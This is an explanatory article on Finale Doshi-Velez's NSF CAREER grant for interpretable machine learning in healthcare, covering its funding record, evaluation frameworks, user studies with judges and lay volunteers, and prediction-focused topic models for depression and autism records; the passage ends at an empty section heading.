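# Finale Doshi-Velez's NSF CAREER award for interpretable machine learning in healthcare

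## The award and what it proposed

Finale Doshi-Velez is a professor of computer science at Harvard University. According to the Kempner Institute's profile *Finale Doshi-Velez*, she heads the Data to Actionable Knowledge group there and works at the intersection of machine learning, healthcare and interpretability. She received her doctorate from MIT in 2012, did two years of postdoctoral work at Harvard Medical School, and joined Harvard's engineering school as an assistant professor in 2014.

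In February 2018 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's basic research outside medicine, began funding a five-year project on interpretability led by Doshi-Velez. She and the Google researcher Been Kim had defined interpretability in a 2017 paper as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. The project aimed to build summaries of patient data that a clinician can read and that also help with a particular medical decision. A summary can easily meet one of these requirements without the other, and most of the proposal deals with that problem.

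### The CAREER programme

The money came through CAREER, NSF's programme for early-career faculty. The agency's *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)* (2017) sets out the rules for the round that closed to computer scientists on 19 July 2017. Applicants had to be untenured and hold a tenure-track post as an assistant professor or the equivalent. They could apply once a year, in at most three rounds, and could win only once. They had to apply alone, and NSF returned proposals with a co-principal investigator without reviewing them. The agency expected to make about 450 awards a year across all its fields.

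Unlike an ordinary research grant, a CAREER award requires the applicant to propose teaching along with the research and explain how each supports the other. NSF says that discovery and learning strengthen each other, and that researchers who teach get their findings to a large audience sooner. It also hopes that five years of stable funding early in a scientist's career will shape how they work for the rest of it. The teaching can be for anyone from schoolchildren to the general public, as long as it relates to the research, and the applicant's department head must write a letter supporting both parts. The educational promises in Doshi-Velez's abstract were therefore part of what NSF agreed to fund.

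### The grant record

The award number is IIS-1750358, where IIS stands for NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems. Grantome, a website that mirrors NSF's grant data, lists Harvard as the recipient, a term of 15 February 2018 to 31 January 2023, and a total cost of $436,764. A 2018 notice from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), *Finale Doshi-Velez and Yaron Singer named Sloan Research Fellows*, separately confirms that Doshi-Velez held a CAREER award.

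The dollar figure may not be the final total. NSF pays some CAREER awards in full at the start and others in instalments, as continuing grants, so a mirror may list an amount that later payments increased. For example, NSF has committed about $418,000 of an estimated $597,729 for a different grant, *CAREER: Toward Interpretable AI*, awarded to Zhengming Ding at Tulane University. The mirrored figure for Doshi-Velez's award is still plausible as a final total, because the minimum for a five-year award in computer science was $400,000 and NSF told applicants that many of its programmes preferred to stay near the minimum so they could fund more people. Grantome lists no project title and no extension of the end date, and an extension without new money would not change the total.

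The grant's face value works out to about $87,000 a year, including university overheads, which is much closer to the cost of one doctoral student than to that of a clinical trial.

The records also disagree about the year. Grantome files the award under fiscal year 2017, while Doshi-Velez's CV dates it to 2018, presumably because the funding began in February 2018. That date falls in federal fiscal year 2018, which started in October 2017, so Grantome's label probably follows the proposal instead. The proposal would have reached NSF by the July 2017 deadline, in fiscal year 2017, and the award number begins with 17. Similarly, Grantome puts a workshop grant numbered 1834466, which started in April 2018, under fiscal year 2018. Two records are thin evidence for a rule, but neither suggests that NSF funded the project a year earlier than the CV implies.

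### The argument of the abstract

Doshi-Velez begins the abstract by saying that developers were about to use machine learning in settings that nobody had fully described, such as self-driving cars, personalised news feeds and systems that recommend treatments. A learning system in such a setting works towards a technical objective, an incomplete formula for scoring its outputs.

Her example is clinical decision support, software that gives predictions or recommendations to a clinician, who makes the decision. Such software will never have a patient's full history, and it may also lack information about which of many side effects the patient is willing to tolerate. Suppose two patients have identical records, but only one would accept weight gain in exchange for relief from depression. The software would produce the same output for both, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't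 help, because those data don't include this preference.

Clinicians, however, can ask for information the software lacks, so they need to see why it recommends a drug and judge whether that reason holds for the patient. Doshi-Velez draws from this the general challenge of designing systems that both predict well and explain their predictions.

This argument assumes that clinicians will notice when a model's reasoning has gone wrong and act on it, because an explanation protects a patient only if they do. In the abstract, Doshi-Velez calls interpretable models "essential to safety" in healthcare but does not examine this assumption. It may well be true in some settings and false in others, and finding out which requires experiments with users.

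The project addressed the narrower problem of finding summaries of complex data that keep the patterns relevant to a given decision. She named this problem domain-targeted interpretability. Scientists often explore large datasets with unsupervised generative models, which are statistical accounts of how the data could have arisen from a small number of hidden factors. Topic models, for example, describe a patient record as a mixture of a few groups of co-occurring terms. Scientists fit these models without specifying which outcome matters, and the fitting procedure favours whichever factors account for the most data. This may do no harm when a dataset has a few dozen variables, but when it has thousands, the strongest patterns can easily be ones the investigator has no use for.

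Doshi-Velez gives the example of a psychiatrist who fits such a model to a cohort of patients to help choose therapies for depression. The strongest signals come from diabetes and heart disease. The psychiatrist could easily understand this summary, but it would be little help in choosing an antidepressant.

The other extreme is to train a model only to predict which drug will work, giving up on a readable account of the patients. Many researchers had looked for a middle ground by making unsupervised models more useful for later tasks, but in Doshi-Velez's view none of their methods managed the trade-off. She hypothesized that the two goals could reinforce each other. The abstract gives little explanation, but the reasoning is presumably that a pattern that bears on the choice of antidepressant both interests the psychiatrist and improves the prediction. Whether this works depends on the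 data. If the best prediction comes from adding together hundreds of faint signals, no short summary will capture it, and researchers will still have to trade accuracy for readability.

### Three technical aims and three conditions

The first aim was to develop a "task-constrained" method and the inference techniques it needed. As the name implies, the model must still describe the data, but only descriptions that perform well enough on the chosen task are acceptable. This constraint can make inference, the computation that recovers the hidden factors from the records, harder, and standard procedures may no longer apply. Doshi-Velez proposed to combine existing work on inference for traditional unsupervised models with more modern techniques, and to search directly for the dimensions of the data that matter to the task.

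The second aim was to extend the approach to sequential decisions. A doctor in intensive care makes repeated treatment choices, and each dose changes the patient's condition, which affects the next choice. The usual framework for such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which action to take in each situation to maximise reward over the whole sequence. The third aim was to improve performance on the task further while keeping the model interpretable.

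The grant proposed a method mainly for summarising data, with sequential decision making as one extension. The abstract doesn't contain the phrase "reinforcement learning", although much of the laboratory's best-known work from these years concerns treatment policies.

Doshi-Velez promised to test the methods on real problems in personalising treatment recommendations and prognoses for three conditions: sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), depression and autism spectrum disorder. She had already studied two of these for some time. Her CV lists a 2014 paper that grouped children with autism by their other illnesses, and a 2016 workshop paper on topic models for clinical interpretability, written with the psychiatrist Roy Perlis, a co-author on her later depression research. The CV runs to mid-2021 and lists no paper after 2016 with autism in its title, whereas depression and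 sepsis both recur.

A researcher can meet the standard of "real problems" using stored hospital records, without ever showing a clinician the result. The abstract contains no commitment to test the summaries with clinicians and no measure of whether patients would do better. It does contain a promise to share all the project's software freely.

### Teaching and policy work

Doshi-Velez's main educational proposals were to teach early elementary school children about the impact of statistics in medicine, and to teach policy-makers and legal scholars how governments might regulate a right to explanation. Such a right would entitle people by law to reasons for a decision that software made or influenced. The abstract also mentions the high school students, undergraduates, women and researchers from underserved areas whom she brought into her laboratory.

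Doshi-Velez's CV lists statistics sessions for children at Cambridgeport Elementary School in May 2017, January 2018 and May 2019. Only the last falls within the award, and the first came two months before the deadline for proposals. The grant therefore continued this outreach rather than starting it, which NSF permitted because applicants could build on educational projects already under way. The CV does not record how many children attended or what they learned.

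Her teaching for officials has a similar history. She had taught in executive education at Harvard since 2016. She later taught courses aimed more directly at government, one on digital transformation in government in 2018 and 2019, and one on the policy, technology and governance of AI in 2019 and 2021. She also gave guest lectures on national security law at Harvard Law School in October 2018 and October 2019. This part of the promise is the best documented for the award period, at least for the amount of teaching.

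The most visible legal work began before the award. In the fall of 2017, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, convened a working group that included faculty from across the university, according to the center's *AI: Transparency and Explainability*. Doshi-Velez led the group with Mason Kortz, an instructional fellow at the Cyberlaw Clinic. The group asked what it would mean to hold an AI system accountable by demanding an explanation from it. Its main product was the paper "Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation", which the center published on 27 November 2017, about eleven weeks before the award started. In it, the group reviewed the social, moral and legal norms around explanation, then examined where the law already requires one.

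So the paper cannot be an output of the grant's funded period, however closely it fits the work proposed for the grant. Some of the activity that followed the paper did overlap with the award. Doshi-Velez presented the paper to privacy law scholars in 2018 and co-wrote an opinion piece for the Washington Post that March. Her CV also lists contributions to a 2019 report on AI by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to one on AI in healthcare by Britain's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

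The clearest example of advice to regulators dates from 1 July 2021, when several US bank regulators were asking for comments on how financial institutions use AI. Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Response to Request for Information and Comment*, urged them to adopt a more practical definition of explainability and to use recent research to set standards for monitoring AI continuously. She wanted the equivalent of a car's "Check Engine" light. The comment falls well within the award period and draws on her laboratory's research on accountability in healthcare. She described it as a personal effort that did not represent Harvard's views, so it was probably not a formal product of the grant, but it is the kind of activity she had proposed.

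### Tracing papers to the award

A publication date between 2018 and 2023 is also weak evidence that the CAREER award funded a research paper. Doshi-Velez's CV lists dozens of publications from the first half of that period alone, and she had other funding. She won an Air Force young investigator award in 2016, and a Sloan fellowship and a Google research award in 2018. That year, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative also announced, in *AI Initiative Supporting Prototypes Linking Legal and Technical Interpretability*, a separate grant of $135,000 to her laboratory. A paper on interpretable models for depression could fit the CAREER abstract even if another source funded it.

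Two kinds of evidence can settle the matter. Authors normally name their grants in a paper's acknowledgments, and NSF's Public Access Repository, where grant holders deposit their papers, lets anyone search by award number. A search for 1750358 returns three papers:

- a method for finding the few moments in the treatment of dangerously low blood pressure at which clinicians make very different choices, and for drawing recommendations from them;
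- a study of how eight sitting US state judges responded to counterfactual explanations, which show how a model's output would change if some of its inputs were different;
- a neural topic model that learns from documents of which only some carry labels.

The list is incomplete, since at least one paper that credits the award in its acknowledgments is missing from it. A paper's absence is therefore only weak evidence that it was unrelated to the grant. A listing or an acknowledgment is good evidence of a connection, but how much of the work the grant funded remains uncertain, because authors often thank several funders and seldom state what each paid for. Papers with neither are connected to the award only by coming from the same laboratory.

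## When explanations are needed and how to test them

Most of the reasoning behind the award comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which the award did not fund. Doshi-Velez and Kim set out their argument a year before the funding began, and they thank colleagues in the acknowledgments but name no grant. According to the award's abstract, reproduced on Grantome, interpretability helps experts check that a system's outputs are sensible "despite unmodeled unknowns". That phrase briefly restates what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness.

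### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that people want machine learning systems to be safe and fair as well as accurate, but nobody can fully write such criteria down as a formula. For example, no engineer can list every situation in which a partly self-driving car might fail. If a system can show its reasoning, however, a person can check that reasoning against standards the formula leaves out.

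Many systems don't need explanations. Software that sorts mail by postal code can make mistakes without serious consequences, and engineers have studied aircraft collision avoidance long enough to trust it. On this account, explanations become necessary when the problem is not fully specified, so that a model can score well on its stated objective and still be wrong for the real purpose.

The paper's medical example is a clinical system built to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will adhere to the treatment. Suppose it recommends whichever drug lowers cholesterol most in people who take it every day. If side effects lead half of the patients to stop, a weaker drug might do more good, but the system's score would not reflect this.

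This differs from ordinary uncertainty. The same system's prediction of how far a drug will lower one patient's cholesterol may be uncertain, but a statistician can put an error bar on it and narrow the bar with more data. Adding more such records won't make the error bar cover adherence. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this the difference between quantified variance and unquantified bias.

The weakest step is the last one, from incompleteness to explanation. Like the award's abstract, it relies on the person reading the explanation to spot the problem, but the explanation lists only what the system took into account. Other remedies include adding adherence to the objective once somebody has thought of it, or monitoring how patients fare. Doshi-Velez and Kim say only that explanations are one way to make such gaps visible, which seems right. The rest of their paper is about how to check whether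 a particular explanation does so.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Been Kim wrote that researchers mostly judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed replacing it with three kinds of test, which differ in cost and in how much they can prove.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real experts on the real task or a close version of it. To test a system meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors use it to diagnose patients and see whether they make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would help with the same task.

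Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Volunteers might read a patient's symptoms and a treatment rule, then say which drug the system would recommend (forward simulation) or what change in the patient would make it recommend a different one (counterfactual simulation). Researchers can recruit hundreds of volunteers this way, but showing that volunteers can follow a rule doesn't show that a doctor would catch a bad prescription.

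Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher scores the explanation by a formal proxy, such as how few laboratory results a sepsis model uses or how coherent a topic model's word groups are. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy. They also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

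Their rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Someone who claims a better algorithm for finding sparse models only has to show that the models are sparser, but someone who claims to help doctors treat sepsis has to test doctors, or at least test people on a closely related task. Doshi-Velez did not commit to this standard in the award's abstract.

### Tasks, methods and cognitive chunks

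Researchers may learn little about one task from a good experiment on another. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore imagined a large matrix with a row for each real-world task and a column for each method. Each cell would hold a measure of how well people did that task with that method. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the US. With enough cells filled in, an algorithm could look for hidden factors that make tasks or methods alike, much as a film service infers people's tastes from their ratings. It could then predict which method would suit a new task.

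Testing twenty methods on twenty tasks would require 400 experiments, many of them with experts, and the authors concede that this would be expensive. So they guessed at the hidden factors and suggested testing the guesses on laypeople first. For tasks, the guesses include how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model. Preventing an error at a patient's bedside might turn out to resemble moderating a social media post, since both involve a quick decision about a single case.

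Most of the guesses about methods concern cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation. A chunk can be a raw measurement or a concept that groups several things, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. Whether something works as a chunk depends on the reader. A clinician may already group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, while a layperson has to keep track of both. A designer can also define new chunks to shorten an explanation, but the reader then has to learn the definitions.

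### Experiments with imaginary patients

The laboratory tested whether that trade-off is worthwhile. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants used sets of if-then rules to answer questions about meals or medicines for aliens, about whom nobody has prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a learning system. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes on one answer, which left 367 people across six experiments.

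New chunks slowed people down the most, by about six seconds each. Longer rule sets had a smaller effect, and repeating the same terms had no significant effect, although designers of such rules had worked to reduce repetition. Surprisingly, people were slower when a concept was named and defined once than when it was spelled out in full wherever it appeared, by about 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for meals. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had found the same thing in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier version of the experiment with 600 recruits and a single type of question.

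These results don't show that clinicians dislike named concepts, because the participants were meeting each concept for the first time, whereas a psychiatrist has known what "developmental disorder" means for years. The results also concern speed, since none of these variations significantly affected accuracy in the 2019 experiments. But people were both slower and less accurate on questions that asked whether a changed input would change the answer than on questions where they simply followed the rules.

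*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) reports a different experiment, which used people's performance to choose a model. The researchers first trained hundreds of models that were all accurate enough, then measured how quickly people could predict a model's output. Each measurement required a user study, so a statistical procedure used the results so far to pick the next model to test. Over ten rounds, response times fell. On data about whether mushrooms are poisonous, the procedure selected a decision tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, while on census data about income it favoured the fewest features.

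Common proxies for interpretability therefore disagree, and a researcher who picks one without testing it may optimise the wrong thing. One limitation of Lage and colleagues' experiment is that its participants were machine learning researchers, recruited because a pilot on Mechanical Turk had produced results that varied too much between people. A nurse may not find the same things quick to follow.

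Both experiments came from the same laboratory and the same years as the CAREER work, but neither paper acknowledges the award. The 2018 paper acknowledges funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Google and a Harvard fund, and the 2019 paper acknowledges funding from Google, the Berkman Klein Center and NIH.

### Eight judges and a bail tool

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), which is in NSF's repository and credits the award, examined how sitting judges use counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes the most similar person for whom the model's output would have been different. For instance, a defendant might learn that the model would have rated them low risk if they had one fewer prior conviction.

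The model was the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use to help decide whom to release before trial. It takes the defendant's age, the pending charge and seven facts about criminal history, and gives each a whole-number weight. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of arrest on a new charge and one for the risk of missing a court date. A separate flag marks a high risk of arrest for a violent offence. A local table turns these results into a recommendation, from simple release to detention.

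The researchers recruited four judges in a Mountain state and four in a Southwestern one, all from districts that already used the tool. The judges had served for an average of 16 years. In video interviews of about an hour, each judge considered four or five invented defendants based on real cases from an Iowa county. The judge saw the charge, the risk factors, the scores and the recommendation, and reasoned aloud before making a decision. The judge then saw two red boxes, one listing single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation less restrictive and the other listing single changes that would have made it more restrictive. The researchers asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision.

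All eight judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One saw a version with a single missed court date and asked whether the defendant now had only one. Several asked what offense a hypothetical pending charge was for, though the model would treat any charge the same way. The two boxes contradicted each other if the changes were real, because a record can't get better and worse at once, and one judge declared an impasse.

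When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges returned to their original decisions. They said their job was to decide about the person in front of them. After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how a judge might use them. The remaining judges could explain the idea back but behaved as the first four had. One judge said, hypothetically, that a large jump in the recommendation after a small change would raise doubts about the tool. The researchers had hoped judges would use the explanations this way.

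Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Judges reason counterfactually all the time, for example when they ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently. Those questions are about what the defendant did, whereas the red boxes described a different past for the defendant to show how the model worked.

Another, simpler possibility is that learning a recommendation was fragile gave some judges little reason to change their decisions. Several said they relied mainly on the charge and the risk factors and gave the tool's scores little weight. The interview may also have contributed, because a researcher who presents a new box and asks whether the judge wants to revise the decision seems to imply that the box contains new information about the case.

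Eight participants are enough to show that experienced professionals can misread this kind of explanation and that a short training session may not fix it, but too few to show how common the problem is. The researchers found participants through direct requests and referrals. Even with a random sample, an eight-out-of-eight result would be statistically compatible with more than a third of judges reading the boxes correctly. The study had no comparison group and tested only one display. It also didn't measure the quality of the judges' decisions, so it can't show that ignoring the explanations made them worse.

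The study overlaps in subject with the separate $135,000 grant that the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative announced in August 2018. The grant was for explanations with legal force in credit and bail decisions. The laboratory was to build a prototype, then run a randomised trial of how it affected experts' decisions. The judges study covers bail but isn't that trial, because every judge saw the same kind of explanation and none was randomly assigned to go without one. Yacoby and colleagues list large-scale experiments as future work. They acknowledge IBM Research, the Miami Foundation and the CAREER award but not the initiative, so it is unclear whether any of the $135,000 paid for the interviews, though it may have come through the Miami Foundation.

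### Vague definitions and opaque models

*A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* criticises Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 definition for never formalising "explain" or "understandable". Doshi-Velez and Kim would probably agree, since they wrote that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive and proposed using experiments to develop working definitions. On this approach, an explanation is understandable to the extent that people can use it.

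That reply is reasonable, but people can do better at a task without understanding anything, for example by simply obeying an accurate system. To measure the effect of the explanation rather than the quality of the advice, an experiment therefore has to compare how people perform when they get the system's advice with and without the explanation, and ideally include cases where the advice is wrong.

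In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who had earlier written with Doshi-Velez about learning readable sets of rules, argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also argued that simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, as many medical records do.

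This is a strong argument against explaining an opaque model when a readable one would do. It applies less to the award, because Doshi-Velez had proposed to build readable summaries from the start. Readable models also need testing. The Public Safety Assessment is about as simple as a model can be, yet one judge seemed to think that a score of 2 for new criminal activity meant two charges. Judges might do better if they could see the scoring formula, but that would have to be tested.

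### How researchers test explanations now

Few researchers run such experiments. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported any kind of human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, and not every paper in such a broad pool claims to help anybody. A survey of a different set of papers put the share at around 20%. Even at that rate, most of the field relies on proxies.

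The laboratory has tried to make human tests cheaper by running them on simulated users first. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used simple computer models of users to predict which properties of an explanation would help with which task, then tested the predictions on people. They recruited 287 participants, of whom 156 passed comprehension checks. The human results confirmed 7 of the 17 predicted differences between explanations, and none went in the opposite direction.

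Among the better-performing half of participants, 13 of the 17 held. That figure warrants caution because the researchers selected people by the same scores they were comparing. Some of the missing effects may also be real but too small to detect with about ten people in each group. The method looks useful for deciding what to test on people, but Nofshin and colleagues don't propose it as a replacement for those tests.

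In medicine, experts take part in some recent evaluations, but often only as raters. For *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, four medical experts scored the logical coherence of GPT-5's and GPT-4o's explanations on questions the models had got wrong. In *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, three raters preferred explanations written by a language model to scores of how much each part of the report had contributed to a prediction. Such ratings can identify which explanations read well, but not whether they would help a doctor make a better decision. A fluent explanation may also fail to describe what the model computed, which is Rudin's worry.

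The award's later output includes work at the functional level. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, published more than a year after the award's listed end date, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) credit it along with another NSF grant and one from NIH. They study explanations that score each input's influence on the output. One might want these scores to be faithful, meaning that they track how the model responds to small changes, robust, so that similar patients get similar explanations, or simple, with few inputs scored. Unless the model is linear, no explanation can be best on all of these properties at once.

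Their method gives each property a loss L, a number that grows as the explanation gets worse in that respect, and finds the explanation that minimises the weighted sum λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …. The user sets the weights λ. An auditor looking for any trace of a forbidden input could put most of the weight on faithfulness, while someone asking what-if questions could favour robustness. In tests on mathematical functions, the method covered the range of possible trade-offs more reliably than four existing methods. The researchers also applied it to a standard image classifier.

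These tests fit the claim that the method finds good trade-offs. Tadesse and colleagues also say that users can adjust the weights to suit their task, and under the 2017 rule that claim should be tested in an experiment with users. Their main experiments don't include one, so we still don't know whether a clinician would know which weights to choose.

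## Summaries of patient data built for one decision

Doshi-Velez's laboratory used topic models to work on domain-targeted interpretability. The math behind these models explains why diabetes and heart disease dominate the psychiatrist's summary even when the question is about depression.

### How a topic model summarises a record

A hospital record can be reduced to a list of codes for diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, with a count for each. There may be thousands of possible codes. A topic model replaces them with a few groups of codes that tend to occur together.

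The standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation, is based on an imaginary process that generates the records. It uses a small number of topics, each a list of probabilities over all the codes. One topic might give high probability to insulin and blood glucose tests, another to psychotherapy and anxiety. Each patient has a mixture of topics, say 70% of the first and 30% of the second. To produce each code in the record, the process picks a topic in those proportions and then picks a code from that topic. Fitting the model means searching for the topics and mixtures that make the actual records most probable. A clinician can then read the most probable codes in each topic, and a patient's mixture serves as a short summary.

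This procedure uses no information about a decision. A supervised topic model adds a label to each record, such as whether an antidepressant worked, and predicts it from the patient's mixture of topics, using a weight for each topic. Fitting now maximises the joint probability of the terms and the label, in the hope that the label will pull the topics towards what matters for the decision.

In practice, the label has little influence on the topics. Suppose a record has 200 terms and the model gives each a probability of about 1 in 150, which is a loss of about 5 nats per term (a nat is a unit of log-probability). The terms then add 1,000 nats to the total loss. A balanced yes-or-no label adds 0.69 nats if the model guesses and nothing if it predicts perfectly, so better prediction can reduce the total by at most 0.69 nats. Topics that fit the terms just 0.1% better reduce it by 1 nat, which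 is more than perfect prediction would.

The model therefore keeps the diabetes topic. Hughes, Hope and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction-Constrained Topic Models for Antidepressant Recommendation*, point out that this happens because correct inference in such a model will essentially ignore the label, not because of a programming error. They cite a survey of healthcare prediction tasks in which supervised topic models did little or no better than unsupervised ones.

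### Making prediction a constraint

Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017) showed in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* why counting the label many times over, an obvious fix, can fail. During training the model has both the terms and the label, and with enough copies the label largely determines the mixture. A new patient has no label yet, so the model must infer the mixture from the terms alone, and training does not ensure that this works. In a toy problem with 350 points and two clusters, the error rate stayed at about 40% however many copies the researchers used. Their method reduced it to about 25%.

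That method, prediction-constrained training, looks for the model that best fits the terms among those that predict the label well enough from the terms alone. If w stands for the terms and y for the label, this amounts to maximising

λ log p(y|w) + log p(w).

The first part measures prediction and the second measures how well the topics fit the record. The number λ sets how much weight prediction gets relative to fit. Hughes and colleagues suggest setting it to about the number of terms in an average record. In the example above, with λ = 200, the label would contribute up to 139 nats instead of 0.69. They posted the paper in July 2017, the month CAREER proposals were due, so it was a starting point for the award rather than a result of it.

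The laboratory and its clinical collaborators later tried the method on the psychiatrist's problem, using the records of 81,630 adults with depression to predict who would settle on a stable prescription for at least 90 days (Hughes, Pradier and colleagues, 2020, *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability*). They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Summarizing the records as ten topics gave an AUC of 0.627, almost the same as the 0.628 from a simple regression on all 9,256 codes plus demographics. A large set of decision trees did better, reaching 0.661.

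The topics were readable. One collected signs of treatment-resistant depression, and another covered routine primary care. But although this summary was relevant to depression, it didn't help with choosing between antidepressants, which was the decision in Doshi-Velez's example. Models trained for each of 11 antidepressants predicted no better than a general one. When the researchers used the topic models to suggest three drugs per patient, at least one had worked for 58.1% of the patients they could assess. When they suggested the same three common drugs to everybody, the figure was 60.2%. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different subsets of patients and the models hadn't been trained to rank drugs. The topics may not have helped because the drugs are too alike for coded records to separate them.

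Even with a larger λ, prediction-constrained topics still mix useful terms with common ones that have no bearing on the label, because every term in a record has to come from some topic. On film reviews, for instance, a prediction-constrained topic associated with high ratings included "time", "picture" and "films".

### A switch for every word

Ren, Kunes and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Prediction Focused Topic Models via Feature Selection*, gave those terms somewhere else to go. They credit the CAREER award along with Oracle Labs, though NSF's repository search doesn't return the paper. Their model produces a record as follows:

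1. The patient gets a mixture of topics, as before.
2. For each term, the model flips a weighted switch that comes up "relevant" with probability p, called the inclusion prior.
3. If the switch comes up relevant, the term comes from one of the patient's topics. Otherwise it comes from a single extra topic, π, that all patients share.
4. The label depends only on the mixture, so terms from π have no influence on it.

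A term also cannot appear in both π and an ordinary topic, so insulin, for example, must be either relevant or irrelevant for the whole cohort.

Ren and colleagues explain the effect with a lower bound on the quantity they want to maximise:

log p(y, w) ≥ E[log p(y|w, ξ)] + p E[log p_β(w|θ)] + (1 − p) log p_π(w).

ξ stands for the switches, β for the ordinary topics and θ for the patient's mixture, and E means an average over the possible values. The first term measures how well the relevant words predict the label. The second measures how well the ordinary topics fit the words, scaled down by p. These two terms match the prediction-constrained objective, with p corresponding to 1/λ.

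The third term measures how well the extra topic fits the words. A single topic can capture how common each word is but not which words occur together, so assigning a word to it usually worsens the fit. The model should do so only when the harm to prediction from keeping the word would outweigh the loss of fit. Ren and colleagues kept π so simple because a richer alternative would reduce that loss, and the model would then assign useful words to it.

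The bound is more useful for explanation than for computation. When no word can come from both sources, some of the probabilities in the bound are zero and their logarithms are infinite, as the researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix. They instead maximise a different bound, in which each word has a relevance score between 0 and 1 that is the same in every record.

### Epilepsy, films and restaurants

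The medical test used records of 3,804 patients with autism spectrum disorder, one of the three medical conditions the award covers. It predicted which patients had epilepsy, using 3,600 possible diagnoses as inputs. Ren and colleagues also predicted ratings of 1 to 10 from 5,006 film reviews and ratings of 1 to 5 from 10,000 Yelp business reviews. Coherence measures how much more often a topic's top words occur together than they would by chance. The figures are averages over five runs.

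| Data and measure | Standard supervised model | Prediction-constrained | Prediction-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism records: AUC (higher is better) | 0.590 | 0.701 | 0.748 |
| Autism records: coherence | 1.412 | 2.178 | 2.639 |
| Film reviews: error (lower is better) | 1.682 | 1.298 | 1.305 |
| Film reviews: coherence | 0.362 | 0.492 | 1.987 |
| Yelp reviews: error (lower is better) | 1.162 | 0.953 | 0.952 |
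| Yelp reviews: coherence | 0.848 | 1.080 | 3.258 |

On the reviews, coherence rose sharply while prediction stayed level with the prediction-constrained model. On the autism records, both coherence and prediction improved, as Doshi-Velez had hoped when she proposed that the two goals could reinforce each other. The best models kept only 5% to 20% of the words. The new method also does more than select words that correlate with the label. When the researchers ran the standard model on film reviews with the same number of words chosen by each approach, the error was 1.313 with the new method's words and 1.694 with the correlated words.

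The epilepsy model may partly have been recognising records that already described seizures, since its task was to identify patients who had epilepsy, not to forecast it. The leading terms in the topic that most strongly predicted epilepsy included convulsions and "grand mal status", a prolonged seizure. The paper also lists 3,423 records for training and 381 for validation, which together make up the whole dataset. If the researchers used those 381 records both to choose their final models and to report scores, the scores are probably a little too high.

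The method also depends on choosing p well, and nobody knows the right value in advance for real records. In simulated data where a quarter of the words were relevant on average, setting p to 0.25 recovered 96% of the relevant vocabulary, but setting it to 0.15 recovered 43%.

Later work from the laboratory found a more serious limit. In *On Learning Prediction-Focused Mixtures*, Sharma, Zeng and colleagues (2021) extended the switches to continuous measurements and studied when they fail. The more structure a measurement has, the more the fit suffers when the model treats it as noise, so the model keeps irrelevant measurements if they form very distinct clusters. In a simple example, the researchers proved that as those clusters move apart, the ordinary, unfocused solution eventually scores better than the focused one.

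Diabetes and heart disease are strong patterns of this kind, so the method may work poorly in the case that motivated it. The autism results may show this problem, since three of the top five terms in the topic least associated with epilepsy were diabetes codes. Those codes may have helped the prediction, or they may have stayed in the topic because they occur together so reliably.

### Topics with labels attached

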